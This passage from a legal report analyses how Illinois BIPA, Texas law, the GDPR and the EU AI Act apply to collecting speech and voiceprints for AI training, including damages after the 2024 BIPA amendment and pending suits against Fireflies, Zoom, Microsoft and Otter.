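MediaPost's *Meta Defeats Privacy Suit Over 'Voiceprints'* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Judge Charles Breyer dismissed a suit against Meta because the plaintiff had consented to the alleged voiceprint collection by accepting Meta's ordinary terms of service. The plaintiff, a Californian named Nicholas Robinson, had accused the company of collecting his voiceprint when he made a call with Messenger.

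Robinson's case and *Delgado* both concern Messenger, but they involve different statutes. Robinson sued under an anti-hacking law, and a general permission can defeat a claim that a company acted without authorisation. BIPA requires a release and a notice about the voiceprint itself that states a purpose and a period. Terms of service could include all of this, but a broad clause about personal data does not.

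Breyer's reasoning would help the builder of the large corpus little, even in California, because Robinson had an account with Meta, while most of the 500,000 speakers have never accepted any terms from the builder.

### The 2024 amendment and *Clay*

Section 20 of BIPA sets damages at $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or the person's actual losses if those are greater. A successful plaintiff can also recover legal fees and ask for an injunction. The injunction might extend to destroying a model, which a later section covers.

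Until 2024 the number of violations could be enormous. In *Cothron v. White Castle* (2023), the Illinois Supreme Court held that a new claim arises every time a company collects someone's biometric data. Suppose the builder of the large corpus computes one embedding per clip. The average speaker has 360 clips, so the 10,000 Illinois speakers would have 3.6 million claims:

10,000 × 360 × $1,000 = $3.6 billion

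At $5,000 each, the total would be $18 billion. Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026) reports that the judges in *Cothron* recognised the risk of "annihilative liability" and left it to the legislature.

The Illinois legislature amended the law in August 2024. A company that repeatedly collects the same identifier from the same person by the same method now commits one violation of section 15(b), and the person can recover at most once for it. A parallel rule covers repeated disclosure to the same recipient under section 15(d).

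The legislature did not specify whether the amendment applied to lawsuits already under way. In *Clay v. Union Pacific*, decided on 1 April 2026, the Seventh Circuit held that it does. Under Illinois law, changes to remedies apply to pending cases, but changes to substantive duties do not. According to Sidley, the judges pointed out that the legislature had amended the section on damages, left the duties in section 15 alone, and referred to what a person may "recover".

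They also described damages as discretionary. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *BIPA Amendment Precluding Per-Scan Recovery Held Retroactive* explains that $1,000 and $5,000 are therefore maximums, and a judge may award less.

The amendment applies to a corpus collected today, regardless of what *Clay* decided. The ruling matters mainly to older cases such as the Alexa case, where the plaintiffs had counted at least two violations per person. Even with only one recovery per person, damages for 1.18 million people would still total between $1.18 billion and $5.9 billion. *Clay* does not bind Illinois state courts, including the one hearing the Siri case, and the Illinois Supreme Court could disagree with it.

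### What the large corpus could cost

The table shows the maximum statutory damages if the builder computed and kept embeddings of all 10,000 Illinois speakers without releases, and a court treats the embeddings as voiceprints. The amounts differ under different views of how many times each person can recover.

| Recoveries per speaker | All violations negligent | All intentional or reckless |
|---|---|---|
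| One in total | $10 million | $50 million |
| Two: no retention policy, no release | $20 million | $100 million |
| Three: the same, plus unlawful disclosure | $30 million | $150 million |
| Five: every duty in section 15 | $50 million | $250 million |

Legal fees would be extra. A builder who has read the statute and violates it anyway will find it hard to argue mere negligence, so the right-hand column is more realistic for planning.

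The Illinois speakers account for about 10,000 of the corpus's 500,000 hours. On the lowest estimate of liability, the builder risks $1,000 to $5,000 per hour to keep this 2% of the data, which is more than most recordings are worth. The builder could leave these recordings out but, as before, would have difficulty finding them.

### Does *Clay* allow five recoveries?

The journalists claim damages under all five subsections, "as construed in" *Clay*, but that overstates the ruling. According to the National Law Review, the judges had to decide whether the amendment merely clarified the old law and whether it applied to pending cases. Neither question concerns how many subsections a person can recover under.

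The statute itself gives the plaintiffs a better argument. Section 20 allows recovery "for each violation", and failing to publish a policy is a different violation from collecting a voiceprint without a release. The new limits mention only sections 15(b) and 15(d), and each applies to repeated violations of the same kind. A defendant can argue that "at most, one recovery under this Section" means one payment under section 20 for all violations. That would fit the legislature's aim of avoiding ruinous awards, but it reads too much into the sentence, which is about a single violation of a named subsection.

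At least one judge has allowed a single plaintiff more than one recovery. ZwillGen's *Biometric Back-and-Forth* (2024) describes a November 2024 ruling in *Gregg v. Central Transport*, in which Judge Elaine Bucklo applied the amendment and calculated that one plaintiff could recover up to $15,000, with one award each under sections 15(a), 15(b) and 15(d). *Gregg* later became one of the cases in *Clay*, but that appeal was about timing.

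Lawyers who defend companies don't agree either. Reed Smith's *The Clay Decision* puts the limit at $1,000 or $5,000 per person. Kogan's *BIPA Game Changer* describes the limit as one recovery per person "per violation type", which is closer to the plaintiffs' view.

So separate recoveries are plausible, though *Clay* neither establishes nor rules them out. Five recoveries are still unlikely in most cases because the plaintiffs would have to prove five different violations. A builder who kept the large corpus in-house, secured it properly and sold nothing would have violated at most sections 15(a) and 15(b).

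Sharing voiceprints could increase the total. The limit on disclosure claims covers only repeated disclosures to the same recipient. If the builder sent the embeddings to three companies, a plaintiff could argue for three recoveries, and each additional recipient might add $10 million to $50 million. Similarly, the limit on collection claims covers only repeated collection by the same method. Replacing the embedding network and processing the same audio again might count as a new method, although a judge could well treat it as the same one.

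### Texas

Texas's biometric statute, the Capture or Use of Biometric Identifier Act, also covers voiceprints. The state's attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, but individuals can't sue. Meta paid Texas $1.4 billion in 2024 to settle a case about face recognition. According to Loevy & Loevy, this was the largest privacy settlement any single state had obtained at the time, and Meta had also paid $68.5 million over Instagram's use of biometric data in Illinois.

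A Texas law on AI that took effect in January 2026 narrowed the state's biometric statute by exempting the use of biometric identifiers to develop and train AI models, unless someone uses the system to identify a specific individual. A developer of a transcription model therefore faces much less legal risk in Texas than in Illinois, but a developer of speaker-identification software can't rely on the exemption.

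### Claims over a recognisable voice

Biometric laws regulate the data a company takes from a voice, while voice-likeness claims concern imitation and can succeed even if the developer never computed an embedding. The journalists make both kinds of claim against Meta. Besides BIPA, they rely on the Illinois Right of Publicity Act, including 2025 amendments that prohibit unauthorised digital replicas, and they want a share of the profits Meta made from their voices.

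David Greene, a former host at the US public radio network NPR, is suing Google in California over an AI voice in NotebookLM, a tool that can turn documents into podcast-style conversations. Google filed a demurrer, arguing that his claims would fail even if the facts he alleged were true. A judge overruled it in October 2026, so Google now has to answer the claims (Coats, *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court*, 2026). The judge has not found that Google copied Greene's voice.

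These claims suit people whose voices listeners would recognise. An unknown caller on a radio phone-in would struggle to show that a generator imitates her, but BIPA would protect her as much as it protects the host if the developer computed her voiceprint. A developer of a speech generator has to consider both kinds of claim, and a BIPA release alone does not permit imitation of the person who signed it.

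### Withholding a feature from two states

Meta's automatic translation for Reels, its short videos, produces speech in another language that mimics the original speaker. The journalists say Meta has withheld this feature only in Illinois and Texas, for reasons "widely reported" to involve those states' biometric and voice laws.

If the withholding shows that Meta acted knowingly, it would support the $5,000 figure. The journalists also call the withholding an admission that Meta's voice products are otherwise aimed at people in Illinois. Both inferences are shaky. A company may withhold a product because the law is unclear, and companies will have less reason to be cautious if courts treat caution as an admission.

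Withholding the feature probably reduces Meta's risk from new users, because a tool that copies a voice has to process a sample of it. But people in Illinois lose a translation tool that many of them might gladly have signed a release to use. If Meta trained the underlying model on Lindsey Dorcus's audiobooks, withholding the feature also does not undo that training.

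## Applying European data protection law to speech

The GDPR covers many more recordings than BIPA because it protects all personal data, including biometric data, which it treats as sensitive. A builder needs a legal basis to process almost any recording of a person in Europe. Stricter rules for special category data apply if the builder processes the voice to identify the speaker, or if the recording reveals the speaker's health or another protected trait. The same file can therefore fall under the stricter rules in one project but not in another.

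The GDPR applies to builders established in the EU, and to those elsewhere who offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. Several European regulators rejected Clearview AI's argument that it fell outside the regulation. Clearview is a US company that scraped photographs for a face-search service. An American builder who downloads European podcasts only to train a transcription model has a better case, since it does not help anyone look people up, but relying on that would be risky.

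### When a recording is personal data

Article 4(1) of the GDPR defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". A person is identifiable if the builder or someone else has means of identifying them that are reasonably likely to be used. In *Breyer* (2016), a case about the IP addresses of visitors to German government websites, the EU's Court of Justice held that means don't count if the law prohibits them or they would take disproportionate time, cost and labour.

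In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that coded comments are not automatically personal data for everyone who holds them. The Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that handles failing banks, had collected comments from a bank's shareholders and creditors, replaced their names with codes, and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. The court held that an opinion relates to the person who expresses it, but that the comments were personal data for Deloitte only if Deloitte could reasonably identify who wrote them. The agency could identify the writers, so when it collected the comments, it had to tell them that Deloitte might receive the data.

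Suppose the builder of the small corpus replaces the speakers' names with codes and sends the clips to an annotation company. The company might cite *SRB* to argue that it holds no personal data. This argument is weaker for speech than for typed comments, because the clips still contain the speaker's voice. The company could compare a clip with named recordings online, and the tests described earlier show how well that can work. The argument is more plausible for a speaker with no public recordings. The builder still has the payment records, so the clips are personal data for the builder, and the privacy notice has to mention the annotation company.

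### When a voice becomes biometric data

Article 4(14) of the GDPR defines biometric data as personal data that results from "specific technical processing" of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics and that allows or confirms their unique identification. A speaker embedding fits this definition well. An ordinary recording probably falls outside it, because the GDPR's introductory text says photographs are biometric data only when someone processes them by technical means that allow unique identification, and the same reasoning should apply to sound.

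The EDPB's voice-assistant guidelines call voice data "inherently biometric personal data". Taken literally, that would make every voicemail biometric even before any software had processed it, which is hard to reconcile with Article 4(14). The description matters less in practice than it seems, because the EDPB requires an exception to Article 9 only when a company processes the voice to identify someone uniquely, or when the data is sensitive for some other reason.

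Article 9(1) contains this second condition. It prohibits processing "biometric data for the purpose of uniquely identifying a natural person" unless an exception applies. Under the EDPB's 2020 guidelines on video surveillance, a shop needs an exception if it stores templates to recognise returning customers, but not if its cameras estimate customers' age and sex to choose advertisements without creating templates for recognising individuals.

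Diarisation falls between these two cases. A tool that computes embeddings to separate two voices in one podcast, then deletes the embeddings, creates biometric data, but its purpose is to sort clips. The better view is that this is not unique identification, though the tool arguably singles out one person from everyone else in the recording, and the Court of Justice has not settled how much "uniquely identifying" requires. If the tool keeps the embeddings to recognise the host in next week's episode, it does much the same as the second shop.

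Article 9 is even harder to apply to speech generation. Developers who train on an embedding of each clip, as JD.com's do, want to imitate a voice and may not care who the speaker is, so they could argue that Article 9 does not apply to the embeddings. But they also compare embeddings to check that the generated voice matches the real one. This is technically the same operation as speaker verification, so a cautious developer would obtain explicit consent.

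### When speech reveals health or another protected trait

Article 9 also covers data concerning health and data revealing ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs or trade union membership, among other things. The Court of Justice has interpreted these categories broadly. *OT* (2022) concerned a Lithuanian law that required certain officials to publish declarations naming their spouse or partner. The Court held that publishing a partner's name counted as processing sensitive data, because the name can indirectly disclose someone's sexual orientation.

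In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), the EU Court of Justice held that orders for pharmacy medicines are health data even if the customer might be buying for somebody else. In an earlier ruling against Meta, in a case involving Germany's competition authority, the court held that the prohibition on processing sensitive data applies whether or not the revealed information is correct and whether or not the company wanted it. In the same ruling, it added that when a company collects a mixed set of data in bulk without separating it, the prohibition covers the whole set if it contains even one sensitive item.

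Under these rulings, a company that runs a Parkinson's classifier on a recording is clearly processing health data, even if the result is wrong, as most positive results would be in a general population. If a podcast guest describes her chemotherapy, both the recording and the transcript contain health data.

The law is much less clear about a voice that is merely hoarse or accented. If data counts as special category whenever software might deduce a sensitive trait from it, almost every recording qualifies, because almost every voice gives some hint of origin or health. The distinction between ordinary and sensitive data would then mean little for speech. But *OT* concerned a deduction that any reader could make from a name, and the court has not ruled on an inference that needs a classifier nobody has run. The builder's inventory of possible inferences helps here, because a trait that anyone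 can hear is closer to the facts of *OT* than one that software detects only in laboratory conditions.

Take Maria Keller's message about moving Thursday's appointment. The table applies the questions to three uses of it.

| Question | Transcription | Speaker recognition | Illness detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the message personal data? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does the processing create biometric data? | Probably not | Yes, when the software computes an embedding | Only if the measurements could identify her |
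| Is the purpose to identify her uniquely? | No | Yes | No |
| Does it reveal health? | Only if the words or context do | Only if the words or context do | Yes |
| Does Article 9 apply? | Usually not | Yes | Yes |

The context could change the first column. If she left the message with a cancer clinic, the transcript would be health data too.

### Choosing a legal basis

Every use of personal data needs one of the six legal bases in Article 6. Special category data also needs one of the exceptions in Article 9. Builders often confuse the two lists, partly because consent appears on both.

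| Ground | Is it an Article 6 basis? | Is it an Article 9 exception? |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate interest | Yes | No |
| Consent | Yes | Only if explicit |
| Data the speaker has manifestly made public | No | Yes |
| Scientific research | Not by itself | Yes, where EU or national law provides for it |

Consent under Article 6 can be any clear affirmative act, such as pressing "record" after reading a notice. Explicit consent requires an express statement, such as a signed sentence agreeing to the use of a voiceprint. In the UK's version of the regulation, *Article 9 Processing of special categories of personal data* still requires explicit consent to cover "one or more specified purposes". A paid speaker's contract might also be a valid basis under Article 6, since the contract is for recording her. Article 9 has no general exception for contracts, so a builder who wants voiceprints still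 needs explicit consent.

The exception for public data is narrow. In the Meta case, the Court of Justice asked whether users had chosen, with full knowledge, to make the data accessible to an unlimited number of people. A podcast host who talks about her own depression has probably made that choice, but if she talks about her brother's depression, he has not made it. A host whose speech shows early signs of Parkinson's has published her voice, but it would be strange to say she has deliberately published a diagnosis she may not know about. In another case, brought by the privacy campaigner Max Schrems, the court held that his public remark about his sexual orientation did not permit Meta to use data about it from other sources.

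The GDPR gives a builder more flexibility to use data for research, but not a general permission. It treats research as compatible with the original purpose of collection, subject to safeguards such as pseudonymisation. The research exception in Article 9 depends on a law that provides for the research, and national laws differ. A university studying speech disorders has a much stronger claim to the exception than a company that describes its product development as research.

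### Legitimate interest and Opinion 28/2024

Most builders who scrape speech will rely on legitimate interest as their legal basis because they can't ask everyone for consent. The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026), finalised on 10 November, set three conditions for doing so. The interest must be lawful, clearly stated, and real and present. The processing must be necessary, meaning that the builder could not reasonably achieve the same result by a less intrusive method. The speakers' interests and rights must not outweigh the builder's interest. The builder has to assess and document all three conditions before the processing starts.

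The EDPB had already applied this test to AI in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024 at the request of Ireland's data protection regulator. It accepted that developing a conversational assistant, for example, can be a legitimate interest. It assessed necessity by asking whether a developer could reach the same goal with less personal data. In balancing the interests, it gave weight to what people could reasonably expect, considering where they had published the data, their relationship with the developer and whether they knew the data was online.

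A podcaster expects strangers to hear her voice but may not expect a company to train a voice generator on it. Someone who rang a radio phone-in ten years ago has less reason to expect either. The EDPB suggested measures that could tip the balance in the developer's favour, including a delay between collection and training to give people time to object, and an unconditional right to opt out. Like the removal requests described earlier, an opt-out helps only people who know they are in the corpus.

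The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), published as a consultation draft in July 2026, cover models that generate audio as well as text and images. They also cover developers who reuse a dataset that somebody else scraped. The suggested precautions include defining precisely what to collect, considering synthetic data, and leaving out websites that clearly oppose scraping or that structurally contain certain types of data. A developer may not have to notify each person individually if that would be impossible or take disproportionate effort.

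Legitimate interest does not lift the ban on processing sensitive data, an issue that Opinion 28/2024 left aside. The July draft addresses this issue using *GC and Others* (2019), a ruling about Google's search results. The Court of Justice held that the ban applies to a search engine only within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities", which in practice means when someone asks it to remove a link. The EDPB considers this reasoning can be relevant to sensitive data that a scraper collects incidentally, if the scraper has taken measures to keep such data out and prevent its spread.

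In Germany, the Higher Regional Court of Cologne was more generous to AI developers. In May 2025 it refused, in preliminary proceedings, to stop Meta from training AI on public Facebook and Instagram posts, relying partly on the same ruling. The analogy with search engines is imperfect, because a search engine can remove a link in seconds but a developer can't easily remove one speaker from a trained model.

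### When a model counts as anonymous

The GDPR does not apply to anonymous data, so developers would like their finished models to count as anonymous. Opinion 28/2024 says that a model is not anonymous simply because its weights are numbers. It gives the example of a speech generator fine-tuned on one person's recordings to mimic their voice, which cannot be anonymous because its purpose is to produce personal data.

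For other models, the EDPB set a two-part test. The likelihood of extracting training subjects' personal data directly from the model must be insignificant, and so must the likelihood of obtaining it through queries, deliberately or by accident. The assessment must consider all means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, including people who get hold of a model the developer meant to keep private. Regulators will look at how the developer selected and cleaned the data, whether the training method limited memorisation, and how well the model resisted attacks such as membership inference.

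Developers who fine-tune a generator on recordings of a few dozen people would find it hard to argue that the model is anonymous, given the membership inference results described earlier, though training with differential privacy would strengthen their case. The developer of a large generator has to prove that it is anonymous after general training, and there is too little evidence to support that claim.

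Whether a model contains personal data also affects what happens if its training was unlawful. If it does, the unlawful training may make its later use unlawful too, and another company that deploys the model should check how it was developed. If the model is anonymous, the EDPB considers that the earlier breach should not affect its later operation. The developer remains liable for the breach itself, and regulators can order it to erase the dataset or even the model.

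### The AI Act's rules on biometrics and emotion

The definition of biometric data in the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI systems, uses most of the GDPR's wording but leaves out the requirement that the data allow or confirm unique identification. Measurements of pitch and loudness that are too coarse to identify anyone can therefore be biometric data under the AI Act but not under the GDPR.

This matters for emotion recognition, which the act defines as inferring people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. The definition excludes systems that analyse only a transcript, and systems that detect a raised voice or a whisper without inferring an emotion from it. Pain and fatigue are physical states and do not count as emotions.

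Since 2 February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned systems that infer emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. According to the European Commission's guidelines, a call centre may not use voice software to track its employees' emotions but may in principle track its customers'. This distinction is hard to maintain when employees and customers are on the same recording. Even where it is legal, scoring customers' anger is unreliable, for the reasons given earlier.

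The act defines biometric categorisation as assigning people to categories on the basis of their biometric data. Since the same date, it has banned systems that do this to deduce a person's race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. The list does not include health, age or accent, but the ban would cover a system that uses accent as a proxy for race. The ban exempts the labelling and filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets, so a builder may label a corpus by ethnic background to check that it is balanced, but still needs an exception under Article 9 of the GDPR for the labels.

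Since 2 August 2026, organisations that use permitted emotion recognition or biometric categorisation systems have had to tell the people exposed to them, with exceptions for law enforcement. Both uses can also count as high-risk, according to Biometric Update's *EU Parliament backs delaying AI Act deadlines for biometrics, high risk applications*, and high-risk systems must meet requirements for data quality, documentation and human oversight. Those requirements were due to start in August 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) reports that amendments MEPs approved on 16 June postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems of this kind.

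These bans apply to selling, deploying or using an AI system, so they do not directly prohibit collecting emotional speech. A builder who labels recordings "angry" or "calm" should still ask what the buyer plans to do with them. The act also requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data (see the section on documentation).

### The Digital Omnibus in December 2026

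In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. None of the changes is law yet. The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Rudl (2026) reported in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Parliament expected to settle its own position in February, after which the two must negotiate. That may take some time. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, found the camps in Parliament still far apart in early October, and *Ranking* (2026), by the privacy group noyb, counted more than 1,000 amendments.

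The Commission wanted the definition of personal data to say that information is not personal for an organisation that can't reasonably identify the person, even if somebody else can. That would have strengthened the annotation company's argument about coded clips, but the EU's data protection authorities objected that it would narrow the definition significantly. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the Council decided to keep the existing definition and add rules on pseudonymisation. In an earlier draft, the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), member states added that non-personal data may become personal when someone passes it to a person who can identify the subject. A builder who publishes coded clips would therefore have to consider everyone who might download them.

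A second proposal would create an Article 9 exception for sensitive data that is present incidentally and residually in AI training data. The June draft requires developers to take measures to avoid collecting such data and to remove it once they find it. If removal is impossible or would take manifestly disproportionate effort, such as re-engineering the model, they must keep the data from influencing outputs or reaching anyone else.

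This would help a developer whose corpus contains a few stray remarks about illness, but not one who wants to process voices as biometric data. The draft excludes cases where sensitive data about a person's voice is used "in a way that goes beyond incidental or residual existence", so a speaker-recognition developer would still need explicit consent or another existing exception. A separate proposal for biometric verification would not help someone assembling a corpus, because it covers only systems in which the user alone controls the voiceprint or the key to it, such as unlocking a phone by voice.

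The most contentious proposal concerns legitimate interest. Under the June draft, developing AI "may be regarded as carried out for a legitimate interest", where appropriate, unless the person's rights override it or another law requires consent. noyb's *AI* (2026) calls the text approved in October a "digital expropriation" that would make processing for AI automatically lawful. Rudl calls the legal basis shaky but reports that it remains Article 6, with a right to object.

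The June wording keeps the balancing test, so noyb's description goes too far. But declaring AI development a legitimate interest in law could make regulators and judges more reluctant to find that a speaker's rights outweigh it. The data protection authorities thought the provision unnecessary, according to a slide summary of their joint opinion in *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*. Opinion 28/2024 already allows developers to rely on legitimate interest if they pass the test, so a new provision would most benefit developers who might fail it.

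### The small corpus

The recordings of the 4,000 paid speakers are personal data because the builder knows their names. If the builder only trains a transcription model and computes no embeddings, the recordings are probably not biometric data, and consent or the speaker's contract is enough under Article 6.

The sample notice in the previous section says that the builder will use a voiceprint to check that each clip contains only the speaker's voice. This is speaker verification, because it compares a clip with a known person's embedding. The Council of the EU's June draft treats both verification and identification as functions of biometric data, and Article 4(14) already covers data that "confirm" who someone is. The builder should therefore ask for explicit consent.

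A BIPA release is not enough by itself to serve as that consent. European speakers must be able to withdraw consent as easily as they gave it, and a single signature should not cover both the voiceprint and unrelated uses. The builder could ask for separate agreement to transcription, voiceprint checks and speech generation, and still accept speakers who agree only to transcription. A person would need to check those speakers' clips in place of the voiceprint check.

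The speakers may mention their health while chatting. Instructing them not to, and deleting any such remarks they still make, would keep most of this information out of the training data. A builder who wanted the remarks, say for a medical transcription model, would need explicit consent to use them.

### The large corpus

The large corpus is also personal data, although many of its 500,000 speakers are unnamed. The builder has no consent from most of them and will have to rely on legitimate interest. Accurate transcription is a legitimate aim, but necessity is harder to show because the builder has to explain why it needs 500,000 hours of scraped speech when openly licensed recordings exist. The builder could gather evidence by training on 50,000 hours first, then measuring how much the error rate falls with each addition.

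To strengthen its case on the balance of interests, the builder could publish a list of the podcast feeds, wait several months before training and exclude sites that object. It would also make sense to leave out phone-ins, support groups and recordings of children, because the people speaking in them are least likely to expect this use or to learn of it.

Sensitive remarks are certain to appear in a corpus of this size. Suppose that 2% of the hours contain someone's health information, and that a filter on the transcripts catches 95% of those hours (both figures are invented):

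500,000 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 500 hours

The builder would remove 9,500 hours and unknowingly keep 500. Whether keeping those 500 hours is lawful today depends on how far *GC and Others* applies to training data, which the EDPB has so far addressed only in a draft. The Omnibus exception seems to fit this situation closely, but the builder can't rely on it yet. A builder who deliberately collected health podcasts could not call the data incidental under either the judgment or the exception.

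Diarisation is defensible with the same precautions as in Illinois. Honouring objections is a less obvious problem, because searching the corpus for the voice of a guest who wants to be removed means computing embeddings of everyone else's clips. She can give explicit consent for her own voiceprint, but the other 499,999 speakers have not consented to theirs. Article 11 of the GDPR helps somewhat, since it does not require a builder to identify people solely to comply with the regulation. The guest could instead supply the episode and time, if she knows them.

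### How the GDPR's purpose test differs from BIPA's

Under *Zellmer*, an embedding is a voiceprint if it can identify someone, whatever the developer intends, whereas under Article 9 the intended use can decide whether the strictest rules apply. The table compares the likely results.

| Processing | BIPA, if the ability to identify is enough | GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping recordings for transcription | Disputed | Personal data, needs an Article 6 basis |
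| Computing embeddings to separate speakers in one file | Probably covered if kept, undecided if deleted at once | Biometric data, but probably not special category data |
| Computing embeddings to find a speaker elsewhere | Probably covered | Special category data |
| Computing embeddings to train a voice-cloning model | Probably covered | Biometric data, with Article 9 disputed |
| Screening recordings for Parkinson's disease | Not covered unless it creates a voiceprint | Health data |

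An outside auditor can apply BIPA's test more easily, because the auditor can measure whether an embedding identifies people but not what a company meant to do with it. The GDPR's test suits a builder who has a harmless reason to compute embeddings, and its protection of health data fills a gap in BIPA. Where BIPA applies, it gives companies less room to argue, because they can't substitute legitimate interest for a written release.

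European regulators can impose fines of up to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Individuals can also sue for compensation, but they have to show that they suffered damage, which BIPA does not require for its fixed sums.

The purpose of processing can also change after the data is created. Suppose a developer in Berlin computes embeddings for diarisation and forgets to delete them, and a colleague later uses them to find every recording of a particular politician. Under BIPA, the embeddings were probably voiceprints from the start, but under the GDPR they become special category data only when the colleague runs the search. That search is unlawful unless an Article 9 exception already covers it.

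## Choosing sources of speech and obtaining consent

A builder has the most control over consent before collecting any speech, when they can still choose whose voices to use. Sources differ mainly in whether the builder can contact the speakers.

### Seven sources of speech

| Source | Who can consent | What they originally agreed to | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scraped video and podcasts | Everyone audible, including guests and callers | Publication, or only an interview | Vast supply of natural speech | The builder can't contact most speakers |
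| Public-domain readings | The reader | Free reuse of the recording | Clean audio with a known text | Many readers recorded before voice cloning was common |
| Product users | Each person who speaks, not just the account holder | The product's terms | The company can show users a notice | Visitors never see it |
| Calls and meetings | Every participant | Taking part in the conversation | Real dialogue, sometimes on separate tracks | Confidential content, and hosts can't consent for guests |
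| Volunteers | The volunteer | A particular public project | Speakers know that they are giving data | Later uses may not fit the project's aims |
| Paid speakers | The speaker | A recording contract | Specific consent and contact details | Cost, and pressure to accept the terms |
| Professional voice actors | The actor, sometimes through an agent or union | A performance for one production | Excellent recordings | A clone could take the actor's work |

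Public-domain readings appear to be the safest free source of speech, and speech researchers have relied on them for years. The LibriSpeech audiobook recordings, for example, come from LibriVox, whose volunteers read out-of-copyright books. In *PRAC3 (Privacy, Reputation, Accountability, Consent, Credit, Compensation)*, a study of US voice actors, Sharma, Zhou and Berisha (2025) object that companies have since used such recordings commercially, often without consent. This objection is too strong if applied to copying, since LibriVox readers give up their copyright and allow anyone to reuse the files, but it is fair about informed consent, because someone who read a Victorian novel aloud in 2010 could hardly have expected a machine to learn to speak from the recording.

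Product users are easier to ask for consent, but account records don't reliably show who is speaking. Mondaq's *Illinois State Court Grants Certification of BIPA Class* reports that the evidence in the Siri case described earlier showed more than 13 million Apple IDs with an Illinois billing address and a device that could run Siri. That is more than the population of Illinois, so some people evidently have several accounts. A child or a visitor can also talk to a device without having an account.

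### Copyright permission and the speaker's consent

An audiobook usually involves at least three sets of rights. The author or publisher controls the text, the producer often owns the recording, and the narrator has rights over the use of her voice. As Sharma and colleagues note, US copyright generally protects particular recordings but not the voice itself. A publisher that can license 10,000 audiobooks to a developer may therefore still be unable to consent to voiceprints or clones on the narrators' behalf. The narrators' contracts might give the publisher that power, so the developer should ask to see them.

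If a narrator signs a release for her voice but a publisher owns the copyright in the recordings, the developer still needs the publisher's permission to copy them, unless an exception such as fair use applies.

Builders can misread open licences in the same way. The standard Creative Commons licences do not license privacy or publicity rights. The licensor agrees not to assert her own rights of this kind, as far as the licensed use requires, but she can't waive anyone else's. If a podcaster publishes an interview under one of these licences, the builder has permission to copy the file but has no permission from the guest.

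The builder therefore needs two fields for each recording, one for the copyright licence and one for the speaker's consent. The consent field would be empty for most of the large corpus.

### Guests in other people's meetings

Meetings contain the natural conversation that developers of spoken-dialogue models need, and one participant can start recording everyone. Plaintiffs in several recent lawsuits say they were recorded this way. Most of the details below are allegations.

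Katelin Cruz, who lives in Illinois, joined an online meeting of a local nonprofit in November 2025. Someone there had turned on Fireflies, an AI assistant that records and transcribes meetings, using the nonprofit's account. Her lawyers allege in *Class Action Complaint* (Werman and Frawley, 2025) that Fireflies took her voiceprint although she had no account and had never accepted its terms. They say the software can announce its presence but does not tell participants that it collects voiceprints.

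The lawyers infer the voiceprints from a feature called "Speaker Recognition". For live meetings, the feature is weak evidence of voiceprints, because the meeting platform identifies which account is speaking and a tool could use that to label the transcript. But Fireflies also advertises that it can tell speakers apart in audio files, which may carry no account information, so it probably does analyse voices. The complaint does not allege that Fireflies trained models on Cruz's voice.

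As a test, the plaintiffs in a September 2026 suit against Zoom recorded a meeting with Zoom's AI Companion switched on, according to *Zoom class action claims AI Companion collects voiceprints without consent* (Richards, 2026). Guests without Zoom accounts reportedly saw only a pop-up that read "AI Companion has been turned on." The plaintiffs then gave the audio and short unlabelled samples of the same people's voices to Scribe, a Zoom tool for developers. They say Scribe matched each sample to the right speaker by voice alone.

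If the account is accurate, Scribe can recognise people, which would help the plaintiffs under the test in *Zellmer*. The account is weaker evidence that AI Companion can do the same, because that depends on Zoom's reported statement that the two run on the same technology. The plaintiffs also allege that Zoom left meeting hosts to obtain consent, even though it warned investors about BIPA in its annual reports.

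Microsoft faces a similar suit over live transcription in Teams. ClassAction.org's *Class Action Lawsuit Alleges Microsoft Teams Unlawfully Captures and Stores Users' Biometric Information* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs accuse the company of storing measurements of each participant's pitch, cadence and timbre to work out "who said what, when". The proposed class excludes people who were using an enrolled voice profile at the time, presumably because they had at least chosen to give Microsoft a voice sample. In May 2026 Microsoft asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that its "routine transcription functions" create no voiceprints because they do not identify anyone personally (Adlin, *Microsoft Says Teams Info Not 'Voiceprint' Under BIPA*, 2026).

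The case most relevant to training data concerns Otter.ai, another meeting assistant. Justin Brewer had no Otter account when he joined a Zoom call that its software was recording. He says he did not know Otter would keep the call or use it to train speech recognition, according to Gizmodo's *Otter AI Sued for Allegedly Recording Work Calls Without Consent*. Otter's privacy policy told customers to get consent from "co-workers, friends or other third parties", according to ZwillGen's *The First Major AI Meeting Assistant Lawsuit* (2026). Readers had to combine two clauses to learn that Otter could keep recordings indefinitely. One let Otter keep data for as long as its purposes required, and the other listed AI training, which has no natural end, among those purposes.

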